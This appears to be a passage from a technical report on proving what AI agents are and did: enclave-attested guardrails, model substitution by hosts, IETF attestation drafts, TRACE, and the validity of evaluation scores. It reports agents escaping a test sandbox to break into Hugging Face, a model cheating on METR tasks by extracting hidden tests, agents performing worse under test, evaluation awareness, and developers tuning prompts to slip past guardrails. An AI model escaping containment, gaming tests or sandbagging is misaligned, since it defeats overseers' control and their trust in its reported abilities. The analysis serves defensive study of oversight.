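| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
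| Answering the same prompts | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact-check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Answering the same questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

The paper's introduction gives the average increase as 34%, but that covers only the first two rows; the average of all four is 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between requests. The extra time comes from encryption and network proxies. Producing the attestation adds only about 100 milliseconds, and the user can verify it in 5 milliseconds. With Loki, users would probably notice the 16 seconds the fact-check takes more than the 4 seconds the enclave adds.

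Nitro keeps the whole software image in memory, including a Linux kernel, so the enclave needs a larger machine. That machine costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 for a small ordinary instance that can run OpenClaw. Over a month, that comes to about $140 instead of $8, before any fees for the models. A business that pays out refunds can easily afford that, but someone who runs a free bot may not want to pay it.

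### How often the guardrails were wrong

Jin and colleagues also measured the guardrails' accuracy. In their test on the ToxicChat benchmark, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. By their figures, about 23% of the test items were unsafe, as were 13% of the items the guardrail let through. If only 1% of the items on a service were unsafe, the same error rates would mean that about 0.5% of the items let through were unsafe, and each of these unsafe items could carry a valid proof.

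Loki caught 81% of the false statements, but it also rejected 39% of the true ones. Of the statements it accepted, 26% were false.

Nobody was trying to cause these errors. A dishonest developer can do worse, because the guardrail has to be open source for users to verify it. The developer can run a private copy and rewrite the agent's prompt until misleading answers pass, much as a seller could practise on the open judge in an "auditor in a box". Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice and still presents a valid proof.

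The proof-of-guardrail paper warns against interpreting or advertising the technique as proof of safety. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, a post for a general audience, repeats the warning but describes jailbreaking (tricking a guardrail into letting something through) as "a much narrower problem" than a missing guardrail. It is narrower in that the developer can no longer switch the guardrail off. But a developer who finds a prompt that gets past the guardrail can use it in every conversation, and finding one may not take long if the guardrail misses 46% of unsafe content.

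The proof's usefulness therefore depends on the guardrail. Llama Guard 3 classifies content as safe or unsafe, and a polite message approving a forged receipt contains nothing toxic, so proof that it ran would give the shop almost no evidence about forgery. A fixed rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment would be more useful. If the wrapper enforces that rule on every payment call, the proof supports the claim that no refund exceeded the original payment, provided the payment records are correct.

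### The models outside the enclave

The language models ran outside the prototype's enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an external service, and the wrapper sent texts meant for Llama Guard 3 to OpenRouter, which forwards requests to companies that host models. *ClawGuard*, Jin's announcement of the prototype's code, therefore goes too far in saying that the system guarantees "honesty about what is running".

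The attested code determines which service the wrapper calls, which model it requests and what it does with the reply, but not which weights produce the reply. If a host answered requests for Llama Guard 3 with a smaller or damaged model, the measurement, the signature and the hash would still be correct.

This gap matters less for the agent's own model, because Proof-of-Guardrail never claims to identify the agent. But it undermines the main claim when it applies to the guard model. Llama Guard 3 is the whole guardrail except for the code that sends it text and acts on its verdict, and the attestation does not cover its weights.

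Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper use TLS with certificate pinning, accepting only a particular certificate or key from the service. This is worth doing because an enclave's network traffic passes through the host machine, which the developer controls. Without an authenticated connection, the developer could intercept each request to the guard and reply "safe". But pinning proves only that the wrapper reached OpenRouter, not which company OpenRouter passed the request to or which weights that company loaded.

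In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) take a related approach that does not require an enclave. They use notarised records of TLS connections to prove what a named service returned, and calls typically take less than three times as long as usual. The same gap remains, because they assume that each outside service behaves as specified. Jin and colleagues likewise leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

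### Could a customer detect a substituted model?

Hosts have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model, and some resellers appear to do so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports a claim about a model's identity but does not prove it. They also excluded OpenRouter because it discloses its routing, so the 45.83% is not an estimate of the risk there.

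Small substitutions are hard to detect from outside. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit quantized versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Another test compared the overall distribution of answers. When the quantized model produced one answer in five, this test flagged the host about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

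Larger swaps are easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a test that flagged a different base model in 78% of trials but a small temperature change in only 8%. Such a test gives a probability for a sample of requests and cannot show which model judged a particular message. It also needs text to analyse, and a guard model's reply is often little more than the word "safe" or "unsafe".

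Llama Guard 3 has public weights, so the shop could run its own copy on a sample of the texts and compare the verdicts. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to investigate, but agreement would be weaker evidence because a cheaper guard would give the same verdict in most easy cases.

### What would close the gaps

The most direct fix is to run the external guard in a TEE that measures its weights. The wrapper would check that TEE's attestation before sending any text, and the shop could then trace a verdict to a particular weights file. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as Llama Guard 3, on an H100 with and without confidential mode. With 64 requests at once, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds and reduced total output by less than 3%. A GPU costs far more than $0.192 an hour, but many developers could share one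 attested guard service.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, already do this in a test environment intended for regulators. Their agent models and a judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, run on TDX and an H100, and a regulator can compare the hash of each model's weights with the expected hash. The judge decides whether a disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of the non-compliant disclosures, depending on the agent's model. Duddu and colleagues write that the judge's accuracy is "empirically evaluated and not proven".

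KNOX also compares each tool call with a plan made before the agent reads anything from outside. These fixed checks blocked every deviation in the tests. The attackers could only plant instructions in material the agent reads, so the tests do not show how the judge would perform against a developer who had practised on it.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the unmeasured agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail or request an attestation for text the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues propose letting developers load only prompts and other material that cannot execute. This would remove most of the danger, but it would also remove much of the reason for using OpenClaw, which can run code and a wide range of tools.

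Restricting what the agent's programs can ask of the operating system would preserve more of its abilities. In 100 cases that Duddu and colleagues tried, their monitor alone stopped 74% of unauthorised operations, and the monitor combined with kernel restrictions stopped all of them. However, KNOX's attestation does not directly confirm that these restrictions were in place, so a verifier has to trust the measured software to have installed them. Jin lists stronger limits on execution as future work and describes ClawGuard as a research prototype.

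Jin and colleagues also propose that users insist on a "best-practice" guardrail, which researchers would identify through shared benchmarks and attempts to break it. Most users will never read a guardrail's source code, so a public list of approved guardrails, with their measurements and error rates, would help them. The shop could then reject a proof for a guardrail that catches only 54% of what it should. A list would not stop a developer from privately practising ways around an approved guardrail, so the list's maintainers would have to keep testing new attacks and withdraw approval from versions that fail.

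Another option is to attest the agent's actions instead of the filter. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a high-performance computing cluster meet constraints derived from its authorised job. For the refund agent, one constraint could be that every payment matches an order. The shop would then need evidence of which payments the agent made, as well as evidence that a filter had checked its messages.

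## IETF drafts and TRACE on recording what an agent is and did

Attestable Audits, PAL\*M and Proof-of-Guardrail use different formats for their signed statements. A company with three agents, each attested under a different scheme, would need three programs to check them, and probably a fourth to read the records of what the agents did. Several people have therefore proposed common formats that layer statements about an agent on hardware evidence. Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents.

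The agent drafts below are Internet-Drafts by individual authors, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author posts a new version. The IETF asks readers to cite Internet-Drafts only as "work in progress".

### The Entity Attestation Token

Three of the drafts build on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format that the IETF published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard. A token is a signed list of claims, each with a label and a value. In the compact binary encoding, the labels are numbers, such as 10 for the nonce and 256 for the device's identifier. A token can also contain other tokens, which may be signed with different keys. For example, a server's token could contain its confidential virtual machine's token, which could contain the agent's token, which could contain a token for each model.

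RFC 9711 has no claims for models, prompts or tools. People who need such claims write a profile, a document that specifies the encoding, the kind of signature and the claims a token must contain.

A claim can hold a sentence that the seller typed or a hash that firmware computed from a file, and the signature covers both in the same way. To judge an agent's token, the shop therefore has to determine whether something beneath the agent measured each field's value or the issuer only asserted it.

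### A token for an agent, field by field

Messous (2026), of Huawei, proposes thirteen new claims in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*. The example token has nine fields and belongs to an agent that configures slices of a mobile network, each of which is a share of the network's capacity for one kind of traffic.

| Field | Value in the example | Measured or asserted? |
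|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | 0102030405060708 | Asserted, unless the chip's certificate names the same device |
| Software name | execution-agent-v3 | Asserted; the operator can give any program this name |
| Model identifier | slice-opt-cnn, version 3 | Asserted, for the same reason |
| Model hash | 9a8b7c6d… | Measured, if software beneath the agent hashed the weights |
| Region of the training data | Germany, France | Asserted by whoever trained the model |
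| Privacy parameter | 0.5 | Asserted by whoever trained the model |
| Input policy hash | a1b2c3d4… | Measured, if software beneath the agent hashed the policy |
| List of software components | A web address | Asserted; the file at that address can change |
| Nonce | abcdef12… | Neither; the verifier chose it and can compare it |

The privacy parameter comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record. Smaller values mean stronger protection, but nobody can tell from the finished weights that the value was 0.5. A proof of training like PAL\*M's could support the number if the measured program calculated it and signed it together with the weights' hash, but Messous does not require this.

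The policy hash is easier to misread because it only identifies a policy document, which a server can hash and then ignore. The shop would also need to know that the measured software enforces the policy. The problem with the web address is simpler to fix, because Messous also allows a hash of the component list in that field.

Of the thirteen claims, only those for the model's weights, architecture and input policy are always hashes. The others include who owns the agent, how long it keeps data and which addresses it may call. The refund agent's seller could set the retention claim to "none" and still store every customer's receipt.

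Even the model hash can be measured or asserted, depending on who produced it. In Messous's design, the hardware measures the TEE, which then measures the model, so the hash does not come from the agent. But Messous also has the agent's operator sign the part of the token that contains the model hash. For the refund agent, the operator is the seller. If the seller's signing key exists outside the TEE, the seller can put the tested model's hash in a token and serve another model. To prevent this, the key has to be confined to a measured program that hashes the weights it loads, and the platform's report has to cover that key. The security and privacy considerations sections in the February 2026 version are empty, so the draft leaves this to implementers.

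An agent with several models gets a nested entry for each. If another company hosts one of them, Messous recommends giving the model's identifier, which the verifier can match against a statement from the provider. As with a guard model hosted elsewhere, the shop then learns the model's name but not which weights produced the response.

The profile also has no separate claims for the system prompt or the agent's tools, though Messous mentions them as possible later additions. Messous wants the agent's code and configuration included in the TEE's startup measurement, but that measurement would not cover a prompt the agent fetches afterwards. The shop could therefore receive identical model claims for an agent with configuration b204 and one with 91bb.

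### Capability claims

An earlier draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), focuses on what an agent can do. It defines eight claims, including one for capabilities and one for constraints. In its example, the agent can plan with three methods, use two language models, browse the web, run code and delegate work. The agent's constraints include restricted access to personal data and a maximum sampling temperature of 0.8.

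Somebody writes these lists. Even the "model fingerprint" claim may contain just an identifier instead of a hash. Messous describes the claims in the Huawei profile as measurable and those in Huang's as abstract. This is fair for the model hash, but the Huawei profile also has a free-text list of capabilities.

Huang's draft includes one claim that could record a test of a capability. It holds the result of a challenge or an outside check, in a format the draft leaves open. For example, the shop could send the refund agent a forged receipt and see whether the agent rejects it. Such a challenge can show that an agent is able to do something. But it matters more to the shop that the agent cannot do certain things, such as pay without a receipt or hand a customer's data to another agent, and no single challenge can establish that. The shop would need to know that the software around the agent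 blocks those actions.

Huang also lets a certifying body endorse a token, but the certifier's signature may cover either the claims themselves or only their schema, which defines how they may be structured. Huang's example has the type "capability-schema". A shop that saw the certifier's name might assume that the certifier had tested the agent, when it had approved only the structure of the claims.

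The draft cites EAT as RFC 9248, although the correct number is 9711. The June 2025 version expired that December.

### Two questions that need different evidence

Even a perfectly measured token would describe only what the agent consists of. Kamimura (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording*, separates the question "Is this system in a trustworthy state?" from "What did the system actually do?". Attestation addresses the first question at the time of measurement, and an activity log addresses the second for the period between two times, but a compromised system can falsify the log.

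Kamimura warns against concluding that a trustworthy server made forty refunds just because the refund agent's server passed attestation at nine o'clock and its log lists forty refunds by noon. Someone could have compromised the server a minute after nine. The logging code could have a bug, or someone could have compromised the logging system separately. The server could also leave a forty-first refund out of the log and still pass every attestation. Finally, nothing proves that the log came from that server.

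The draft deliberately defines no cryptographic binding between the two. Kamimura lists what such a binding would need: a protocol that connects a particular attestation to particular log entries, protection against replaying or swapping them, a clear statement of what the connection proves, and a security analysis of the combination. The draft uses the logging protocol of Kamimura's organisation, VeritasChain, as its example.

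### Binding an action to a platform

Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, attempts such a binding. A recorder writes a signed record of each action, with the authority for it and its outcome. A short token then identifies the action and connects the record to hardware evidence. If the shop let its agent pay refunds of up to $200, the token for one refund might look like this:

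| Claim | Content for one refund | What the shop still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | Refund 4417 | That nobody has used this identifier before |
| Authority | Hash of the shop's permission to refund up to $200 | That the permission was still in force |
| Action | Hash of the instruction to refund $80 for order 1093 | That the agent sent this instruction and no other |
| Outcome | Hash of the payment company's reply | That the money moved |
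| Previous record (optional) | Hash of the record for refund 4416 | That the seller has not cut off later records |
| Platform evidence | Hash of the machine's attestation | That the attestation was fresh and acceptable |

An optional seventh claim helps an auditor find related records elsewhere. Nearly every entry is a hash, which can make the token look more measured than it is. A hash protects the recorder's description from later changes, but the description may have been false from the start. Sokolov says that the binding does not turn a self-reported action into an independently observed fact. The shop has a better source for the outcome, because the payment company keeps its own records.

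The token's reference to the machine's attestation is not enough by itself. A dishonest seller could attach a genuine attestation to a record with a false outcome. Sokolov therefore also places the record's hash under the hardware's signature, as follows:

1. The verifier starts with approved values for a TPM's registers, before any action.
2. When the agent acts, the recorder hashes the finished record, extends a register with the hash and notes this in the event log.
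3. The TPM signs a quote over the registers. The quote's data field combines the same hash with the verifier's nonce.
4. The verifier repeats the extension from the approved values, compares the result with the quote and checks the data field.

The token can then refer to this quote. If the seller later changes the record, its hash no longer matches the one the TPM signed. The verifier has to recompute the register because each new record produces a new value that nobody could have approved in advance.

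Sokolov separates the verdict on the machine from the verdict on the action. An approved server can issue a refund that the shop never allowed, and a compromised server can issue one that the shop permits. A single "valid" result would hide both cases. Refund amounts, like secret test scores, are easy to guess from their hashes, so Sokolov suggests adding a secret or random value where privacy matters.

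The draft does not yet define a complete EAT profile. It leaves the encoding and signing method open, and Sokolov asks the IETF's attestation working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea.

### An experiment with a software TPM

The evidence that the binding works comes from a small experiment. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) used swtpm, a software TPM emulator, on one developer's workstation. Despite the title, the experiment used no hardware root of trust, as Sokolov states. Anyone who controls the workstation can also get the emulator's keys.

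The setup had no working agent or model either. Sokolov made up an action record and extended a register with a labelled digest that stood in for the model. The quote's data field combined the outcome's hash with a fresh nonce. A short checking program then handled four cases:

| Case | What the checker received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A good quote with a fresh nonce | Attested |
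| Different model | A valid signature, but another digest in the model's register | Contested |
| Replay | The old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The old quote with a different outcome | Rejected |

All four came out as intended. Like the tampering tests of Proof-of-Guardrail, they confirm that the program applies its hashes and signatures correctly. They don't show whether a recorder would notice every action of a real agent, or how much the method would slow the agent down. Sokolov nevertheless concludes in the paper that a reviewer can trace an output to its origin "without taking the operator's word for any step". That goes too far, because the reviewer still relies on the operator's recorder to describe the action. The later draft is more careful on this point.

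Sokolov also points out that although any such record of a language model binds one outcome to one machine state, a third party usually can't rerun the model to see whether it produces the same outcome. Sampling is random, and even with fixed settings, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

For the draft, Sokolov repeated part of the exercise with Veraison, an open-source verifier, again using the software TPM. Veraison accepted the good state and rejected both a changed outcome and a quote with one altered byte. The run did not use the proposed token or check whether the action was authorised.

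The experiment exposed a practical weakness. The unmodified TPM scheme in Veraison did not compare the nonce in the quote with the one the verifier expected, and nothing else in the experiment did. Sokolov did not test this with an old quote, but such a quote could have passed. If the shop's verifier skips this comparison, the shop may send a fresh nonce and receive a correctly signed answer, yet have no protection against replay. Sokolov proposes extracting the nonce from the signed quote and rejecting the evidence if it differs from the expected one.

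### Recording a whole conversation

A record of one refund does not show why the agent made it. A customer may have supplied a forged receipt, or a web page may have contained a hidden instruction. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording the whole exchange. Birkholz also co-wrote RFC 9334, the IETF's attestation architecture.

A record contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, any available reasoning text, and system events such as a change of permissions. Each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. In the refund agent's record, the shop could trace the steps from the customer's message to the database lookup, the order it returned, and the payment instruction. Agent products store conversations differently, so the draft aims for a format into which software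 can translate records from several vendors.

The draft also aims to use such records to compare an agent's conduct in tests with its conduct in use, since an agent might deliberately perform worse when tested. A shop could make this comparison without access to the model, but it would have to rely on both records being complete.

The record identifies the model only by name and provider. The format has no standard field for a hash of the model's weights, although it allows extra fields. The reasoning text is also weak evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the process that produced its actions, and some providers encrypt the reasoning or leave it out.

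The recorder signs the record at checkpoints during the conversation or when it ends. The signature makes later changes detectable and identifies the signing key. It doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in their security section. An agent that controls its own recorder can omit or falsify entries, and anyone who obtains the signing key can produce records that look genuine. The signer can also backdate the timestamps, so the draft recommends an outside timestamping service.

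Slides for the IETF draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* advertise cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior", but the draft's security section contradicts this. To get closer to such proof, a deployment would have to run the recorder outside the agent's control, route every tool call through it and attest the recorder's software. Sokolov's token could then refer to the conversation by its hash. An action that never reaches the recorder would still leave no entry.

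The five drafts therefore cover different parts of the problem, and three of the listed versions have expired.

| Draft | What it adds | Version and date | Intended status | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Claims about capabilities | 00, June 2025 | Standard | Expired |
| Kamimura | A distinction between state and conduct | 01, January 2026 | Informational | Expired |
| Messous | Claims about models and policies | 01, February 2026 | Informational | Expired |
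| Sokolov | A binding between an action and a platform | 06, August 2026 | Informational | Current |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A format for conversations | 01, August 2026 | Standard | Current |

An "Informational" document would not be a standard even if the IETF published it. The field names and numbers in these drafts can still change, so a company that bought a product described as following one of them should ask which version it follows.

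### TRACE

Companies that sell confidential computing have started a separate effort called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence), a specification for a signed record of how an agent or another protected program ran. On 25 August 2026, OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

TRACE combines existing formats. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that EAT provides the envelope for the claims, RFC 9334 defines the roles, and SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs, provides a way to anchor records in a public ledger. OPAQUE also lists SLSA, which describes how a piece of software was built, SPIFFE, which gives running programs an identity, and EAR, a format for a verifier's results. EAR and the SCITT architecture are still Internet-Drafts, so TRACE depends partly on documents that may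 change.

The reference library's documentation, *TRACE v0.1*, describes a record that combines the hardware environment, the policy, the data classification and the tools the agent called. OPAQUE adds the software that ran. Hardware can support some of these parts more fully than others.

| Part of the record | Strongest available source | What remains asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware environment | The chip's attestation report | The chip maker's word that the key is genuine |
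| Software | Measurements taken at startup | That the software stayed the same afterwards |
| Policy | A hash of the policy file | That the measured software enforces it |
| Data classification | A label attached to the data | That the label is right |
| Tools called | A log kept by the software that relays the calls | That no call went around this software |

The chip cannot distinguish public data from private data, so if the refund agent's seller labels card numbers as public, the hardware will sign the wrong label without raising an error.

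The example TRACE record in the library's documentation gives its time of issue as a count of seconds that corresponds to 23 June 2025, exactly a year before OPAQUE introduced TRACE. The date is presumably a mistake and does no harm in an example, but a signature can be valid even when the values it covers are wrong. A verifier therefore has to check the issue time against a nonce or an independent timestamp.

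The library is at version 0.1 and is labelled "Developer Preview", with a warning that the format may change before version 1.0. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated build systems download such packages repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE, or whether any has caught a false record with it.

### Who stands behind TRACE

OPAQUE sells a platform for running AI on confidential data, and its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work on TRACE. AMD and Intel sell processors with the protections that the records rely on. Microsoft offers confidential computing in its cloud. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi will provide the reference environment for what the backers call sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country or organisation keeps under its own control. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter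 of TRACE, while OPAQUE lists it as a founding collaborator.

Their expertise is useful, because a format that ignored how the chips work would fail. But they all stand to gain if customers start demanding hardware-backed records, so their quotations in the OPAQUE announcement should be read as marketing. A senior AMD engineer says TRACE gives evidence of how an AI "behaved once in production", and OPAQUE's chief executive says it can "prove what they actually did". By Sokolov's more careful standard, TRACE can show what a measured recorder wrote down about the agent.

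The Linux Foundation argues that under its governance, "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". A neutral host can make the specification easier to examine and harder for one vendor to control, but it does not verify the claims in the records. It is also unclear who will host the technical work. OPAQUE's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements.

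OPAQUE is developing related formats for other parts of an agent's operation. In June 2026, it released Agent Manifest as open source, to add verifiable identity to Siddique's toolkit for governing agents. Another release describes extensions for an agent's connections to tools and to other agents. Weight Custody Manifests, a related format, cover the release of model weights, which happens before the agent acts. If weights, identity and conduct were recorded in separate documents, the shop would again have to check that the same hashes appear in each.

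### Would TRACE have helped at Hugging Face?

OPAQUE cites an incident in July 2026 to explain why TRACE is needed. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills and had deliberately reduced some of their usual safeguards. By OPAQUE's account, the agents found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

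The argument is correct but limited. Attestation is good at finding departures from an approved configuration. If OpenAI had approved a test environment with strict limits and somebody had started a different one by mistake, the measurements would not have matched the reference values, and a verifier could have refused to let the test begin.

But OPAQUE's description suggests a different kind of failure. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, so the reduced safeguards were part of the configuration it meant to run. If the way out of the sandbox was also part of that configuration, every measurement, including the sandbox's hash, would have matched and the record would have been valid despite the flaw.

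A log of tool calls could have been more useful, provided the agents' requests passed through the recorder. Staff watching the log during the test might have noticed requests to an outside company and stopped the run. Reading it only afterwards would still have helped them reconstruct the break-in. But requests that left by an unexpected route may have bypassed the recorder, and the log would then have looked normal.

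A trustworthy record would also have had some value for Hugging Face, because the victim of a break-in otherwise has to take the other company's word for which safeguards were active. A signed policy hash, together with the policy itself, could have let Hugging Face check this. OpenAI could have found the way out before the agents did only by attacking its own test environment, not by signing a description of it in any format.

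## What an attested evaluation score leaves open

Suppose the shop holds a signed statement that the refund agent refused 500 of 500 forged receipts in March, the server answering in June reports the same weights and configuration, and every signature is valid. The shop still has to judge what it can infer from the score about how the agent will handle the next receipt. Evaluators face this question even without attestation, because they can correctly calculate several different scores for the same model.

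### Two harnesses, one model

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one evaluation harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces an overly long conversation with a summary.

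| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Including two further effort levels, ARC Prize has twelve scores for the same model on the same tasks. Changing only the effort setting moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three points in the adapter.

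People soon quoted the 99.9% score without mentioning the harness that produced it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had also published that comparison.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version also counted that limit in tokens instead of characters. OpenAI thinks this third change made little difference, but it would have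 altered a hash of the harness, as the two settings would.

Which score is more useful depends on what the shop wants to know. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives all models the same conditions, which helps a customer who is choosing between them. A customer who has already chosen wants to know how the product will perform, and OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both use the two settings. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but its argument is sound for products that use those settings. If the refund agent's seller has written a simpler harness, the 99.9% score is for a different agent.

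The signed statement must include a hash of the harness and of the settings in use, including reasoning effort, to distinguish these results. For the adapter, these hashes are still not enough, because OpenAI's service retains the reasoning and carries out the compaction. As with a guard model hosted elsewhere, a hash of the code that calls the service does not cover the service itself, so OpenAI's software would need its own attestation.

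### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

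| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The weights, tasks, harness and transcripts are the same in all three rows. The second interval is so wide because discarding the attempts with cheating leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

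The shop's test could go wrong in the same way. If the refund agent finds the file that lists which receipts are forged, it can refuse all 500 without examining any. An attested harness that counts only refusals will report a perfect score.

The statement therefore has to cover the scoring rule and the method for deciding what counts as cheating. If a language model makes that decision, the hash should include its weights and prompt, as with any other judge model. If people make it, somebody has to sign their labels too. Binding the transcripts would also help, because an auditor could later apply a different rule without running the agent again.

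| Results to tell apart | Hashes that match | Hashes that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Astra at 62.7% and 98.6% | Weights, tasks, effort setting | Harness, and the provider's software for retaining and compacting reasoning |
| Astra at 62.7% and 17.5% | Weights, tasks, harness | Settings, specifically reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours | Weights, tasks, harness, transcripts | Scoring rule |

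METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A hash can record that wording, but the shop can't infer from the hash how often the agent would cheat under the instructions it gets when deployed.

### Faulty tasks

A hash of the test set shows that everyone used the same questions, including any faulty ones. In SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, models add features to real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended the benchmark to replace an older one, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks.

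In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

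In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that can be passed too easily.

Some hidden tests lower the score by requiring details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail. Others raise it by checking too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this second fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

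The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. Models must therefore be passing broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark by the first count, or 14% by the second. Some of these passes are probably incomplete solutions. Others may be copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

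A SWE-bench Pro score that an enclave signed in March would still verify in August, because the signature doesn't depend on the benchmark's reputation. Duddu and colleagues' idea of a certificate for recognised benchmarks could help if the certificates expire or the issuer can revoke them. The enclave could also keep each task's result encrypted and later sign a corrected score that excludes the faulty tasks. Releasing only the new total would reveal very little more about the model or the questions.

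### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score is accurate only for its behaviour under test. The hash of its weights stays the same when it behaves worse in ordinary use, so checking the hash won't detect the difference.

In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, put models in situations that gave them a reason to deceive, such as having to log a measurement that exceeded a limit. The researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the models' written reasoning, then counted covert actions. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation,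 because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), traced where the remarks came from. It reports that during a stretch of training aimed only at improving the o3 model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked on being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognise particular questions.

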